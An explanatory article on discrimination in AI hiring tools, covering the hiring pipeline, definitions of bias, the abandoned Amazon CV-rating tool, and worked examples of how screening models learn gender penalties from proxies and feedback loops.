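# Stereotypes and discrimination in AI hiring tools: the Amazon recruiting case, audits of language models, and why the harm is called socio-technical

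## Where does AI enter hiring, and what does it mean to call it biased?

AI hiring tools are programs that employers use to find, sort, test and choose job applicants. Some are simple scoring programs, and others run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Employers buy these tools mainly to handle large numbers of applicants. The research survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of more than 250 AI products for human resources (HR) departments and an average of more than 100 candidates for each job posting.

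Some employers also hope that software will be fairer than human recruiters. In field experiments with matched applications, US employers contacted Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white ones. Critics expect the software to automate the same discrimination. Fabris and colleagues consider it an open question whether algorithmic hiring is less biased than older methods and, if so, which types are.

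### From advertisement to offer

Suppose a bookkeeper wants a job with a large retailer. Software affects her chances before she applies, at the sourcing stage, when the employer builds a pool of candidates. The retailer's staff may use an LLM to write the advertisement or search for suitable people, two uses that *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) describes. Advertising platforms then choose who sees the vacancy. Fabris and colleagues report that when a platform optimises for clicks or views, the audience tends to skew along gender and race stereotypes about the job, even if the employer designed a neutral campaign. Job sites also rank candidates for recruiters and recommend openings to job seekers.

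Once she applies, her CV enters an applicant tracking system, the database an employer uses to collect applications, build a profile of each candidate and move them from stage to stage. A program called a parser copies job titles, dates, degrees and skills from the CV into fields. If it misreads a date or misses a qualification, the mistake carries over to any later program that uses those fields.

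The application form may also ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the country or a qualification the job requires. The industry calls these "kill questions", according to *Key findings*, an account of recruitment practice by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). A wrong answer ends the application. The ICO does not count this as an automated decision, because the software only enforces a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate.

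Next, the software scores the bookkeeper. It may return a yes or no, a number, a rating against each required qualification, or a ranking against other candidates. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) treats the form of the output as a choice the employer makes when setting up the system, and one that affects the results. Besides CVs, employers score written answers, psychometric tests and computer games that measure behaviour. In one example from the ICO, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles, and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to complete a personality assessment.

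A recruiter may then review the results, though how closely varies a good deal. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many of those that automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions, in which no person plays a meaningful part. Employers found it hardest to balance speed with human judgement when rejecting people. These findings come from voluntary conversations, not an investigation, and the regulator did not study what happened to applicants. Even when a recruiter makes the final decision, a ranking influences which applications get attention and how the recruiter sees the candidates.

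If the bookkeeper gets through, a chatbot may schedule her interview, or she may have to record answers to set questions on camera with no interviewer present, which researchers call an asynchronous video interview. Some products infer personality or suitability for the job from facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice. The ICO found employers evaluating the language, tone and content of candidates' speech to predict personality types, but it found none processing biometric data, for instance to detect emotion.

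Before the offer, the retailer may run an automated background check and use software to estimate how likely she is to accept a given salary and benefits. If she is hired, her performance ratings and length of stay become data that can train the next screening model. Fabris and colleagues therefore count evaluation on the job as the last of four stages, after sourcing, screening and selection. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) treats interviewing as a separate stage and ends at selection. The boundaries are loose in practice, and the same CV-scoring program can be used for sourcing at one firm and for screening at another.

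Small disadvantages at different stages of hiring can add up to a result that no single step would explain. Fabris and colleagues illustrate this with an invented applicant, a mother with a migration background who is looking for hotel or restaurant work. Job advertisements do not reach her. Someone fills in her database profile hastily, so it ranks low in searches. The video interview software does not recognise her accent. When a firm finally wants her, a recruitment company estimates that she will accept the minimum wage and keeps the difference. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022), a paper on hiring algorithms and US discrimination law, argues that if the early stages remove nearly everyone from an underrepresented group, fairness measures at later stages can help almost nobody in that group.

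### Three kinds of screening tool

Screening tools differ in where their standard of a good applicant comes from, and much of the later argument about bias turns on this.

Some models learn from an employer's past decisions. The employer supplies records of earlier applicants or staff, with an outcome for each, such as whether they were hired, their performance rating or their years of service. The model finds which features of the records went with good outcomes and scores new applicants by those features. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool worked this way. Some game-based assessments work similarly, scoring a candidate by how closely her play resembles that of current employees. All these tools judge applicants by the employer's own history, including any flaws in it.

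A matching tool compares a CV with a job description and needs no hiring history. Simple versions search for keywords and then sort by skills, location or industry. Newer ones convert both documents into long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and measure how close the two lists are. The numbers come from a language model that learned from other people's writing which texts to treat as similar.

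The newest approach is to prompt a general-purpose LLM to screen candidates. The employer or a vendor writes instructions with the job requirements and screening rules, adds the CV, and asks for a score or a recommendation. The appeal of this approach is that two candidates may describe the same experience in different words, and an LLM can recognise that both meet a requirement where a keyword search would miss one of them. The instructions set only part of the standard the model uses to judge candidates. The rest comes from associations in its training text and from post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers and what it avoids.

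Commercial products often combine these methods. For example, an LLM may extract skills that a matching program then compares. A test of one kind of tool is therefore weak evidence about another, and a test of an LLM on its own is only indirect evidence about a product built around it.

### How many employers use them

Estimates of adoption range from about a quarter of employers to nearly nine in ten. In December 2025 the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a US professional body, surveyed more than 1,700 HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Seven of the ten most common uses of AI in HR were recruiting tasks (SHRM, 2026).

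The high figure comes from CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026), and despite that title it is a share of hiring managers who report using AI in at least one stage of recruitment. That is a much lower bar, because a manager who uses a chatbot to write a job description clears it. Resume Genius (2026), a company that sells CV-writing services, gives a breakdown by task from its own survey of hiring managers:

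| Task | Share of hiring managers using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Screening CVs and applications | 58% |
| Writing job descriptions and postings | 46% |
| Matching candidates to jobs by skills | 44% |
| Scheduling interviews | 41% |
| Background checks | 35% |
| Video interviews | 18% |

Official statistics suggest caution about the higher numbers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that only 18% of US firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The abstract gives no separate figure for hiring. It notes that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it, which could include a manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot.

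SHRM's 27% is probably the better estimate of organised use in recruiting, although the respondents came from SHRM's own research panel and the results are unweighted. Job seekers who apply to large companies will probably encounter these tools more often than that.

### Stereotypes, proxies and kinds of harm

A stereotype is a widely held belief about a group of people who share some trait, such as which jobs they want and can do. For example, a recruiter might assume that a woman will be better at caring for clients than at running a department. Fabris and colleagues highlight two stereotypes that recur throughout research on work: people associate men with agency (leadership and the pursuit of goals) and women with communion (warmth and care). Software can repeat such beliefs in what it writes about people or in how it scores them.

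A proxy is information that correlates with a trait such as sex or race without stating it directly. If a CV lists Punjabi as a first language, a model can infer the applicant's probable family background even if the data has no field for ethnicity. Names, colleges, clubs, career breaks and the pitch of a voice in a recorded interview can also be proxies.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a job, an interview or another opportunity from people because of their group. For example, a ranking tool might put a qualified applicant below the cut-off because her name suggests she is Black. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, whether or not a decision follows. For example, an LLM might describe every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man. Evidence of one kind of harm does not establish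 the other. Roy and colleagues complain that audits often report which groups a model links to which occupations without showing that the links change any score or shortlist.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race or age. An overt example is an employer setting its software to reject everyone over 55. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately excludes one group without adequate justification. For example, a rule against CVs with a gap of more than a year could reject far more women than men, because women more often leave work to care for relatives. This would be disparate impact if the employer could not show that the job required unbroken employment.

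Software makes the cruder form of discrimination easy. The ICO audited developers of recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the ICO found that some tools inferred gender and ethnicity from applicants' names and some let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics.

A harm is socio-technical when a technical system produces it together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

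### Three meanings of "bias"

People who call a hiring tool biased may mean that it treats identical applicants differently, that it produces unequal outcomes between groups, or that it is less accurate for one group than for another. A tool can have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and that half of each group could do it well. A screening program ignores names and rejects anyone with a long gap in employment. It advances 40 men and 20 women. Changing the name on a CV from James to Emily doesn't change the result, so the program treats otherwise identical applicants the same, yet men advance at twice the rate of women. The employer could equalize the rates by adding points to every woman's score until 30 men and 30 women advance, but the program would then treat otherwise identical applicants differently depending on the name.

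Equal outcomes can also hide unequal accuracy. Imagine another program that advances 30 men and 30 women, of whom 27 men but only 15 women can do the job. Since half of all the applicants are capable, the program has done no better with the women than choosing at random. Capable women lose places to less capable women, and managers may conclude from the results that women make poor hires. This could happen if the program was trained on few women's CVs and therefore assessed them poorly.

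The hardest case is a tool that is accurate for everyone and still produces a gap. If a job requires a licence that 60 of the men and 30 of the women hold, a program that identifies licence holders without error will advance twice as many men as women. Some measures of fairness allow such a gap if an acceptable ground, such as the licence, accounts for it, while others do not. According to Fabris and colleagues, the choice of measure depends on a person's view of the world, particularly how far they think such differences between groups reflect faulty measurement and unjust social structures. It also matters whether the job really needs the licence, which can't be calculated from the program's output.

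Professions differ in how they assess bias. Outcome measures are the most common in the computer science literature that Fabris and colleagues reviewed. In its principles for selecting staff, which *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* discusses, the American Psychological Association tells practitioners to look for predictive bias, meaning that an assessment systematically scores a group too high or too low. The association explicitly rejects the view that fairness requires equal outcomes.

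The psychologists' position is persuasive where an employer can measure performance well, but often the employer can't. Checking a model's accuracy requires knowing which applicants were good, and the usual evidence is a supervisor's rating or a past hiring decision. If supervisors underrate women, a model that predicts their ratings equally well for both sexes will pass the accuracy test while scoring women too low.

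## What happened with Amazon's recruiting tool?

Between 2014 and early 2017, Amazon developed and then abandoned software that rated job applicants' CVs and marked some of them down for containing the word "women's". Nearly everything the public knows about it comes from Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which Reuters published on 10 October. The article relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. The case has become the standard example of a biased hiring algorithm, but some of what people repeat about it is wrong.

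### How the tool worked

Amazon began the project just before its worldwide headcount more than tripled, to 575,700, between June 2015 and the publication of Dastin's report. The project team, based in the company's Edinburgh engineering hub, grew to around a dozen people. The team wanted software that could search the web for people worth recruiting, and its programs also reviewed applicants' CVs. One of Dastin's sources said Amazon wanted an engine that would take in 100 CVs and return the five people to hire.

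The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. It taught each model to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. According to some sources, the tool rated candidates from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon.

The models learned from CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. Dastin doesn't give the proportion, and Amazon did not disclose how many of its technical staff were women. Vice's *Amazon Pulled the Plug on an AI Recruitment Tool* cites company data showing that men made up 63% of Amazon's whole workforce in 2014, but that figure includes warehouse and office staff as well as engineers.

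By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system rated men and women differently for software development and other technical jobs. The models lowered the score of a CV that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name.

Other preferences were harder to spot. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as coding in various programming languages, so a candidate's wording could affect the ranking more. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", though Dastin attributes this detail to only one person. The models derived their preference for men from patterns in the CVs, and none of the sources described anyone at Amazon programming it in.

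Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found. The sources told Dastin that the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates, since many other details on a CV can be proxies for sex. By the start of 2017, executives had lost hope in the project and Amazon had disbanded the team.

### Why Amazon gave it up

Apart from their gender bias, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs because of faults in the underlying data. Dastin's sources said that the technology was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down.

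Amazon gave a similar explanation. A spokesperson told Vice that the company had discovered the bias in 2015 but cancelled the project later, because the tool did not return strong enough candidates. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), a trade press report, also lists weak candidates among several reasons. Amazon would naturally prefer to blame poor performance than discrimination, but the people who leaked the story also cited poor performance.

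A hiring tool can be almost random, and so useless to the employer, and still consistently penalise women. Suppose that the scores of equally good programmers vary by two stars for no good reason, and that the word "women's" lowers a score by half a star. Women who use the word will score lower on average, even though some of them will outrank better-qualified men.

Amazon's models were bad at identifying good candidates of either sex, so the case is weak evidence of how a more accurate model would treat women.

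### Whether recruiters used it

Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when they searched for new hires, but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon at first declined to comment on the tool and said it was committed to workplace diversity and equality, according to an early version of the Reuters story that survives as Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). In the following days, a spokesperson confirmed to Vice that the program had existed, but said Amazon had used it only in a trial and development phase, never independently, and had not rolled it out to a larger group.

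By 12 October, Amazon was giving journalists a one-sentence statement, which Meyer (2018) quotes in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*: "This was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates." In the updated Reuters story, Dastin notes that Amazon did not elaborate and did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

The two accounts may be compatible. Amazon could argue that a recruiter who looks through a ranked list for people to contact is searching for candidates, not evaluating them. If the company never used the tool "independently", someone presumably used it alongside other methods. Most likely, some recruiters saw the rankings during a trial. That could have affected which applicants got attention, but nobody outside Amazon knows how many recruiters saw the rankings or what they did with them.

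People close to the project disagree about whether the edits worked. A source at Amazon told The Verge that the company eventually fixed the gender bias. Dastin's sources said that Amazon had neutralised particular terms but could not be sure about the rest. The Verge's source may have meant only that the known penalties were gone. To show more, Amazon would have had to compare the edited models' scores for men and women with similar qualifications, and it has published no such test.

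### What nobody has measured in public

Neither Amazon nor Reuters published the models, the training data or any measurement of the bias. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the word "women's" lowered a candidate's star rating, how many of the 500 models penalised it, or how many women had the word on their CVs. The penalty is good evidence that the tool could treat similar applicants differently, but no one has reported what share of women and men it recommended, or whether it was less accurate for women.

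Dastin also doesn't specify what outcome the models learned to predict, such as being hired or performing well in the job. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018), a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes the training data as the CVs of Amazon's existing engineers. Dastin describes them as CVs submitted to the company, which would include those of rejected applicants. This discrepancy makes it hard to tell how much the models copied past recruiters' choices and how much they reflected who had applied.

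No applicant has come forward as someone the tool rejected, and no journalist has named one. This is only weak evidence that the tool harmed nobody because, as Goodman points out, people who never get an interview can rarely identify the practice that led to their rejection. A woman whom the tool ranked low in 2015 would have had no way of finding out, and the public did not hear about the tool until more than a year after the project ended.

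### How the story changed in the retelling

By 2015, about a year after work on the tool began, Amazon had noticed that it was sexist. No source has described the tool as a regular part of the company's hiring. The evidence doesn't support the common story that Amazon hired people with it for years before noticing the problem.

Confusion about the tool's history began the day Reuters published its story. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon axes AI recruiting tool that wasn't too keen on women* (2018) reported that Amazon "had been using" AI to go through CVs since 2014, whereas Dastin had written that the team had been building the programs since then. Two days later, Goodman wrote that Amazon had "stopped using" the software and had cancelled the project after a year. In Dastin's account, the company kept trying until about the end of 2016. Some readers may also have mistaken the ten-year figure for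 the life of the tool, when it is the period over which people submitted the training CVs.

The mistake matters because it changes what the case is evidence of. According to the sources, Amazon found a serious fault in the tool during development, tried to correct it and eventually abandoned the product. If Amazon had instead hired with the tool for years, the case would show large-scale allocative harm, with women losing jobs because of their scores. Some women may have lost opportunities during the trial, but the case is much stronger evidence of how a model can acquire a bias than of how many people such a bias has harmed.

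### Amazon's later screening tools

Amazon continued to automate its hiring. One of Dastin's sources said the company kept a much weaker version of the engine for simple chores, such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said Amazon had formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

In 2022 Vox's technology site, Recode, reported on a leaked internal paper about a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation (AAE). According to ERE, a recruiting trade site that summarised the report, AAE selects applications that resemble the CVs of high-performing current employees. It covers certain corporate and warehouse jobs, and sends the applicants it predicts will succeed straight to an interview, bypassing human recruiters. ERE treats AAE as a newer version of the abandoned tool. The two have a similar purpose, but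 the published accounts don't establish that AAE reused the old models.

The 2021 paper described the model as "achieving precision comparable to that of the manual process" and "not evidencing adverse impact". Precision normally means the share of selected candidates who turn out to be suitable, so a model can score well on it while overlooking many suitable people. In US employment practice, adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another. Amazon's finding is encouraging, particularly because the company wrote the paper for internal use, not publicity. But the quoted passages don't include the selection rates or explain how Amazon tested them.

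At the same time, Recode reported that Amazon was offering buyouts to hundreds of recruiters, and some readers assumed that AAE was replacing them. ERE considers this conclusion hasty, because a company planning large layoffs needs fewer recruiters anyway.

Amazon has since described similar screening in an undated statement on its corporate website. For some types of role, it says, it uses machine learning to move candidates forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their CVs, and recruiters review everyone else. By this account, the software can't reject anyone by itself, unlike a tool that picks five CVs out of 100 and discards the rest. But the candidates it passes over could still be at a disadvantage if interviews are limited and fast-tracked applicants fill many of the places.

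The company also says that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses this tool and that it monitors results by gender and race, but it gives no figures for either claim.

In a newer statement, which looks ahead to 2026, Amazon reports that its technology now assesses how well candidates fit a role during initial screening. It says that those who reach an interview are 24% more likely to get a positive result from their first set of interviews than candidates evaluated without it. This suggests that the newer software is better than the 2014 models at finding people whom Amazon's interviewers like. The figure doesn't help answer whether the software is fair to women, because it leaves out everyone who never reached an interview and Amazon doesn't break it down by sex. The company again states that it tests its systems for fairness, but gives no results.

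Edinburgh remains a centre for this work. Amazon's *Senior Research Scientist, Intelligent Talent Acquisition* (2025), an advertisement for a job there, lists automated applicant evaluation, "person screening" and the detection of duplicate profiles among the group's tools. It also mentions LLMs as part of the group's work on recruiting for corporate jobs. Amazon's *Applied scientist, intelligent talent acquisition*, posted on a job board in 2026, advertises a role building "fair and explainable systems which automate recruitment processes across Amazon".

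Amazon now also offers hiring software to other employers. On 28 April 2026, its cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduced Connect Talent, a product for companies that need to hire large numbers of people quickly. CGTN (2026) reported from the launch that Amazon had hired around 250,000 seasonal workers for the previous holiday period. In *Amazon Connect Talent*, published by the trade publication TechTarget, an AWS vice president said the company had based the product on its own AI hiring systems and called the AI "less judgmental" than humans.

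Connect Talent tests and interviews candidates, whereas the abandoned tool ranked CVs. An employer supplies a job description, and the software writes a skills test and a set of interview questions. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs*, it then interviews each candidate by voice, typically for 10 to 20 minutes, and scores the answers. Recruiters can review the scores and the reasons for them, and they decide whom to hire.

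Quartz (2026) reports that recruiters receive the scores and transcripts without names or CVs. That would stop a recruiter from reacting to a name or a women's college, but AWS says recruiters can also review interview recordings, and a voice often reveals a speaker's sex. Hiding a candidate's identity from the recruiter also does not correct her score if the software has already marked her answers down.

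## How does a screening model learn to mark women down?

A model trained on past hiring can penalise women even if the data doesn't include applicants' sex. If women in the employer's records were hired less often than men, and some words are more common on women's CVs, the model learns to associate those words with a lower chance of being hired.

The best-known account of the problem, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a US law review article, argues that discrimination by algorithms is almost always an unintended result of how people use them and rarely a programmer's conscious choice. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) had already described to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) the stages at which such discrimination can arise. An employer has to define a good employee, collect past examples, and decide which details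 to record about each person and what to do about proxies. An employer could also use proxies to hide deliberate discrimination, but Barocas and Selbst expected the unintentional kind to be far more common.

### From CVs to weights

Training starts with a table that has one row for each past applicant. Software converts each CV into features, which are numbers describing its contents. In the simplest version, each feature stands for one word and is 1 if the word appears on the CV and 0 if it doesn't. A final column holds the label, the outcome the model should predict, which here is 1 if the employer hired the applicant and 0 if it didn't.

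Logistic regression, a common type of model, gives a weight to each feature, such as a word in a CV. It scores a CV by adding up the weights of the words in it, plus a constant, and converting the total into a probability of being hired. Training searches for the weights that bring these probabilities closest to the recorded outcomes. A word gets a negative weight if the employer hired a smaller share of the applicants who used it than of otherwise similar applicants who didn't.

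The total is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the odds are the probability of being hired divided by the probability of not being hired. Adding a weight *w* to the total therefore multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *w*.

### A worked example

Amazon has never published its algorithm, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 8,000 men and 2,000 women applied to an employer, which hired 10% of the men and 6% of the women. The word "women's" appears on 400 of the women's CVs and on none of the men's. The employer also hired 6% of these 400 women, so its recruiters were no harsher on women who used the word than on other women.

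| CVs | Applicants | Hired | Hiring rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "women's" | 400 | 24 | 6.0% | 24 / 376 = 0.064 |
| Without "women's" | 9,600 | 896 | 9.3% | 896 / 8,704 = 0.103 |

If the word is the model's only feature, training sets the weight so that the predictions match the two hiring rates:

weight = ln(0.0638 / 0.1029) ≈ −0.48

The word multiplies the odds of selection by about 0.62. The model learns this penalty because everyone who uses the word is a woman, while most other applicants are men.

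The model has no information about why the employer hired fewer women. Either prejudice or a real difference in qualifications could produce these records. If the women had less relevant experience and the model had a feature for experience, some or all of the penalty would shift to that feature. The weight left on "women's" would reflect the part of the gap that the other features couldn't explain.

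How much the penalty matters depends on how the employer uses the scores. If a fuller model gave the word the same weight, a candidate whose other features gave her a 50% chance would drop to 38%. A strict ranking can be much harsher. The one-word model produces only two scores, so an employer working down its list would reach all 9,600 other applicants before any of the 400. The software might select none of these women, although human recruiters hired 24 of them.

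The remaining 1,600 women score the same as the men because this model has no feature that distinguishes them. A model that used thousands of words as features would probably have several that do.

### Why a shortage of women is not enough

Suppose the employer had hired 10% of the women as well. It would have hired 40 of the 400 applicants with the word and 960 of the 9,600 without it. Both rates are 10%, so the word's weight would be zero. It would still be zero if women had made up 2% of applicants instead of 20%.

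The usual explanation of Amazon's tool, that most of the training CVs came from men, is therefore incomplete. In a model that compares hired applicants with rejected ones, a shortage of women can enlarge this penalty but doesn't create it. If there were 5,000 men and 5,000 women, with the original hiring rates and the word on the same share of women's CVs, the weight would be about −0.34. The penalty would be smaller because more of the CVs without the word would come from women.

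Small numbers also make weights unreliable. If only 20 applicants used a word and each had a 10% chance of being hired, there is a 12% chance that the employer hired none of them, in which case the model would treat the word as a bad sign. Luck can also favour a rare word, so this doesn't explain a consistent penalty against women. Barocas and Selbst describe a more systematic problem, with older workers as the example. If the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger employees who do, a model will mostly learn to value the younger group's credentials.

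Real hiring data fit the worked example fairly well. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in business and data analysis. Women made up 33% of applicants and 34% of hires, so their hiring rate was no lower than men's. Black and Hispanic candidates submitted 13% of applications and made up less than 5% of hires. The researchers trained a model to predict whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview, then simulated using it to choose interviewees. The model chose a larger share of women than the company's recruiters had, but the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees fell from 9.4% to 4.2%. The model was given applicants' race and sex directly, so this isn't a test of proxies.

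*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of missing people from those of wrong labels by deliberately damaging training data. In one dataset, a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and the researchers measured what share of high-earning men and what share of high-earning women it correctly identified.

| Change to the training data | Gap between men and women, in percentage points |
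|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Remove 80% of the women | 9 |
| Remove all the women | 21 |
| Relabel 20% of high-earning women as low earners | 21 |
| Relabel all high-earning women as low earners | 55 |

Mislabelling a fifth of the successful women did as much damage as removing every woman from the data. The researchers ran eight such comparisons, covering sex, race, age, marital status and skin type. In six of them, removing the disadvantaged group did not significantly widen the gap. None of the datasets records hiring decisions, so these effects may be larger or smaller in recruitment. Removing women should matter more in jobs where different features predict success for women and men.

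### Tools that look for likeness

Some tools look for people who resemble the employer's current staff, rather than comparing hired applicants with rejected ones. These tools can penalise women even if the employer hires fairly.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics built screening models from applicants' performance in online games. For each role, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees.

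Suppose a similar tool read CVs instead. Women make up 20% of the employees and 50% of the random profiles, and in both groups a fifth of the women use the word "women's". The word appears on 4% of the employees' CVs and 10% of the random ones. Logistic regression would give it a weight of about −0.98, roughly twice the penalty in the first example. The employer may have treated every female applicant fairly, but the word still counts against a candidate because few women work there.

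A tool may also be trained without negative examples and score each CV by how closely it resembles those of past hires. In the version of the worked example where the employer hired men and women at the same 10% rate, only 40 of the 1,000 people hired had "women's" on their CVs. Such a tool could mark the word down because it is rare, along with any other unusual word.

Goodman explains Amazon's tool this way, and argues that software that searches for CVs like those of a mostly male workforce is almost certain to reproduce that workforce. This explanation is plausible, but it remains unconfirmed because nobody outside Amazon knows what its models predicted.

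Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11% of the positions they could assess. The games did not explicitly record race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The gaps could have come from the choice of employees, the games themselves, or both.

### Why deleting the word doesn't solve the problem

If 300 of the 400 women who used the word "women's" in the first example also listed softball, and nobody else did, the model would give "softball" a weight of zero, because it adds nothing to what "women's" already predicts. If the employer then deleted "women's" and retrained the model, the weight on "softball" would become −0.47, and those 300 women would face almost the same penalty as before.

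CVs contain many such proxies. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tried to remove them from applications to eight US IT firms. They first paired 174,000 men's CVs with 174,000 women's CVs that had similar skills, experience and education. They then trained models to tell which CVs came from women and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

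A simple word-counting model scored 0.85 on the complete CVs. After the researchers removed names, contact details, hobbies and words such as "waitress", it still scored 0.75. A more sophisticated language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped CVs. Some of its clues were obvious, such as "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, but others were ordinary work words. "Overhauled" and "competed" suggested a man, while "organized" and "collaboratively" suggested a woman.

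The researchers had to delete the 40,000 most revealing features to bring the score down to 0.54. Even this score may overstate their success, because they did not retrain the language model after each deletion. A newly trained model might have used clues that the old one had not.

A model that can detect an applicant's sex won't necessarily use that information. Parasurama and Sedoc point out that a biased result also requires biased hiring data. Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues support this. Wrong labels did the most damage in datasets where other features revealed group membership almost perfectly. In two datasets where those features predicted membership less well, the gap between groups did not widen significantly even when the researchers mislabelled every successful member of the disadvantaged group.

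Some proxies are also relevant to the job. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of anonymised CVs, gives the example of a robotics club, which may indicate technical interest as well as an applicant's background. Barocas and Selbst discuss Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would soon leave. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also be a proxy for race, and Evolv chose not to use it, though other companies did. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious rule for deciding when a feature is relevant enough to justify using it despite its correlation with a protected group.

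Data that lack detail can also do harm. Employers often give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, even though it may be a poor guide to her skills. If members of a group attend prestigious universities less often, a model that relies on reputation will overlook capable people in that group. More detailed information might identify them, but Barocas and Selbst note that it costs more to collect.

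### Choosing what to predict

A computer cannot measure whether someone is a "good employee", so the employer has to choose a measurable substitute. Barocas and Selbst stress that reasonable people will disagree about which one to choose, and that each option can affect protected groups differently.

The easiest way to define a correct answer for the model is to use the employer's own past decisions. If recruiters consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, the model learns that rejecting them is correct. Supervisors' ratings can be biased too. Li and colleagues cite research in which managers wrongly rated women as having less potential. Length of service avoids personal judgement, but it can count against women who leave to care for relatives.

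Another drawback of performance data is that employers have them only for people they hired. The company that Li and colleagues studied rejected 95% of applicants before the first interview, so nobody knows how those applicants would have performed in the job.

These missing outcomes can lead a model to favour the group that faced discrimination. Suppose a manager hires men who score at least 6 out of 10 in an interview, but requires women to score 8, and the interview scores never enter the training data. Among employees with similar CVs, the women will tend to perform better, because they had to clear a higher bar. A model trained on fair measurements of performance will then favour women.

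Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a general version of this result, which they call bias reversal. They compare three ways of training a model when past managers set a higher bar for one group:

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Effect of greater past bias on the group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager hired the applicant | All applicants | Lower |
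| Good performance, with every rejected applicant counted as a failure | All applicants | Lower |
| Good performance | Only people the manager hired | Higher |

The proof assumes that managers know something useful that is missing from the data, and that the performance measure is unbiased. It also assumes that the model has access to group membership or can infer it exactly from other features. If the model can only infer it imprecisely, the effect can be in either direction.

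A different kind of prejudice would have the opposite effect. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a hypothetical manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview below average. The women hired would then perform worse than the men, and a model trained on the company's records would mark women down, even if female applicants were as capable as male ones. To know which way its data are biased, an employer has to know how its managers discriminated, and hiring records seldom show that.

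### When a tool's choices become training data

Once an employer uses a model, the model affects the records that will train its successor. Suppose the tool in the worked example ranks the 400 women lower and recruiters choosing from its list are as biased as before, so the women's hiring rate falls from 6% to 3%. If the other applicants' rate stays the same, retraining changes the weight on "women's" from −0.48 to about −1.20, and the word multiplies the odds by 0.30 instead of 0.62. Retraining doesn't always make a bias worse. If the tool had only reproduced the old hiring rates, the weight would have stayed the same.

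Feedback is especially hard to correct when a model rejects everyone in a group, because the employer never collects evidence that the rejections were wrong. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated this in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*. Their model's first training data contained no successful members of a group that made up 15% of the population. The model rejected the whole group, learned only from the people it accepted, and kept rejecting the group through every round of retraining.

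The usual accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. The model scored 0.81 on the data it had collected (0.5 is again no better than guessing), slightly above the 0.80 of a model that started with representative data. On the whole population, it scored only 0.66, while the other model scored 0.76. An employer would see only the 0.81 and 0.80 and could easily choose the worse model.

Rejected people may also stop applying. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies this as a sampling feedback loop, in which decisions change who enters the system, and warns that a group could disappear from the candidate pool. The employer might then conclude that women aren't interested in the job.

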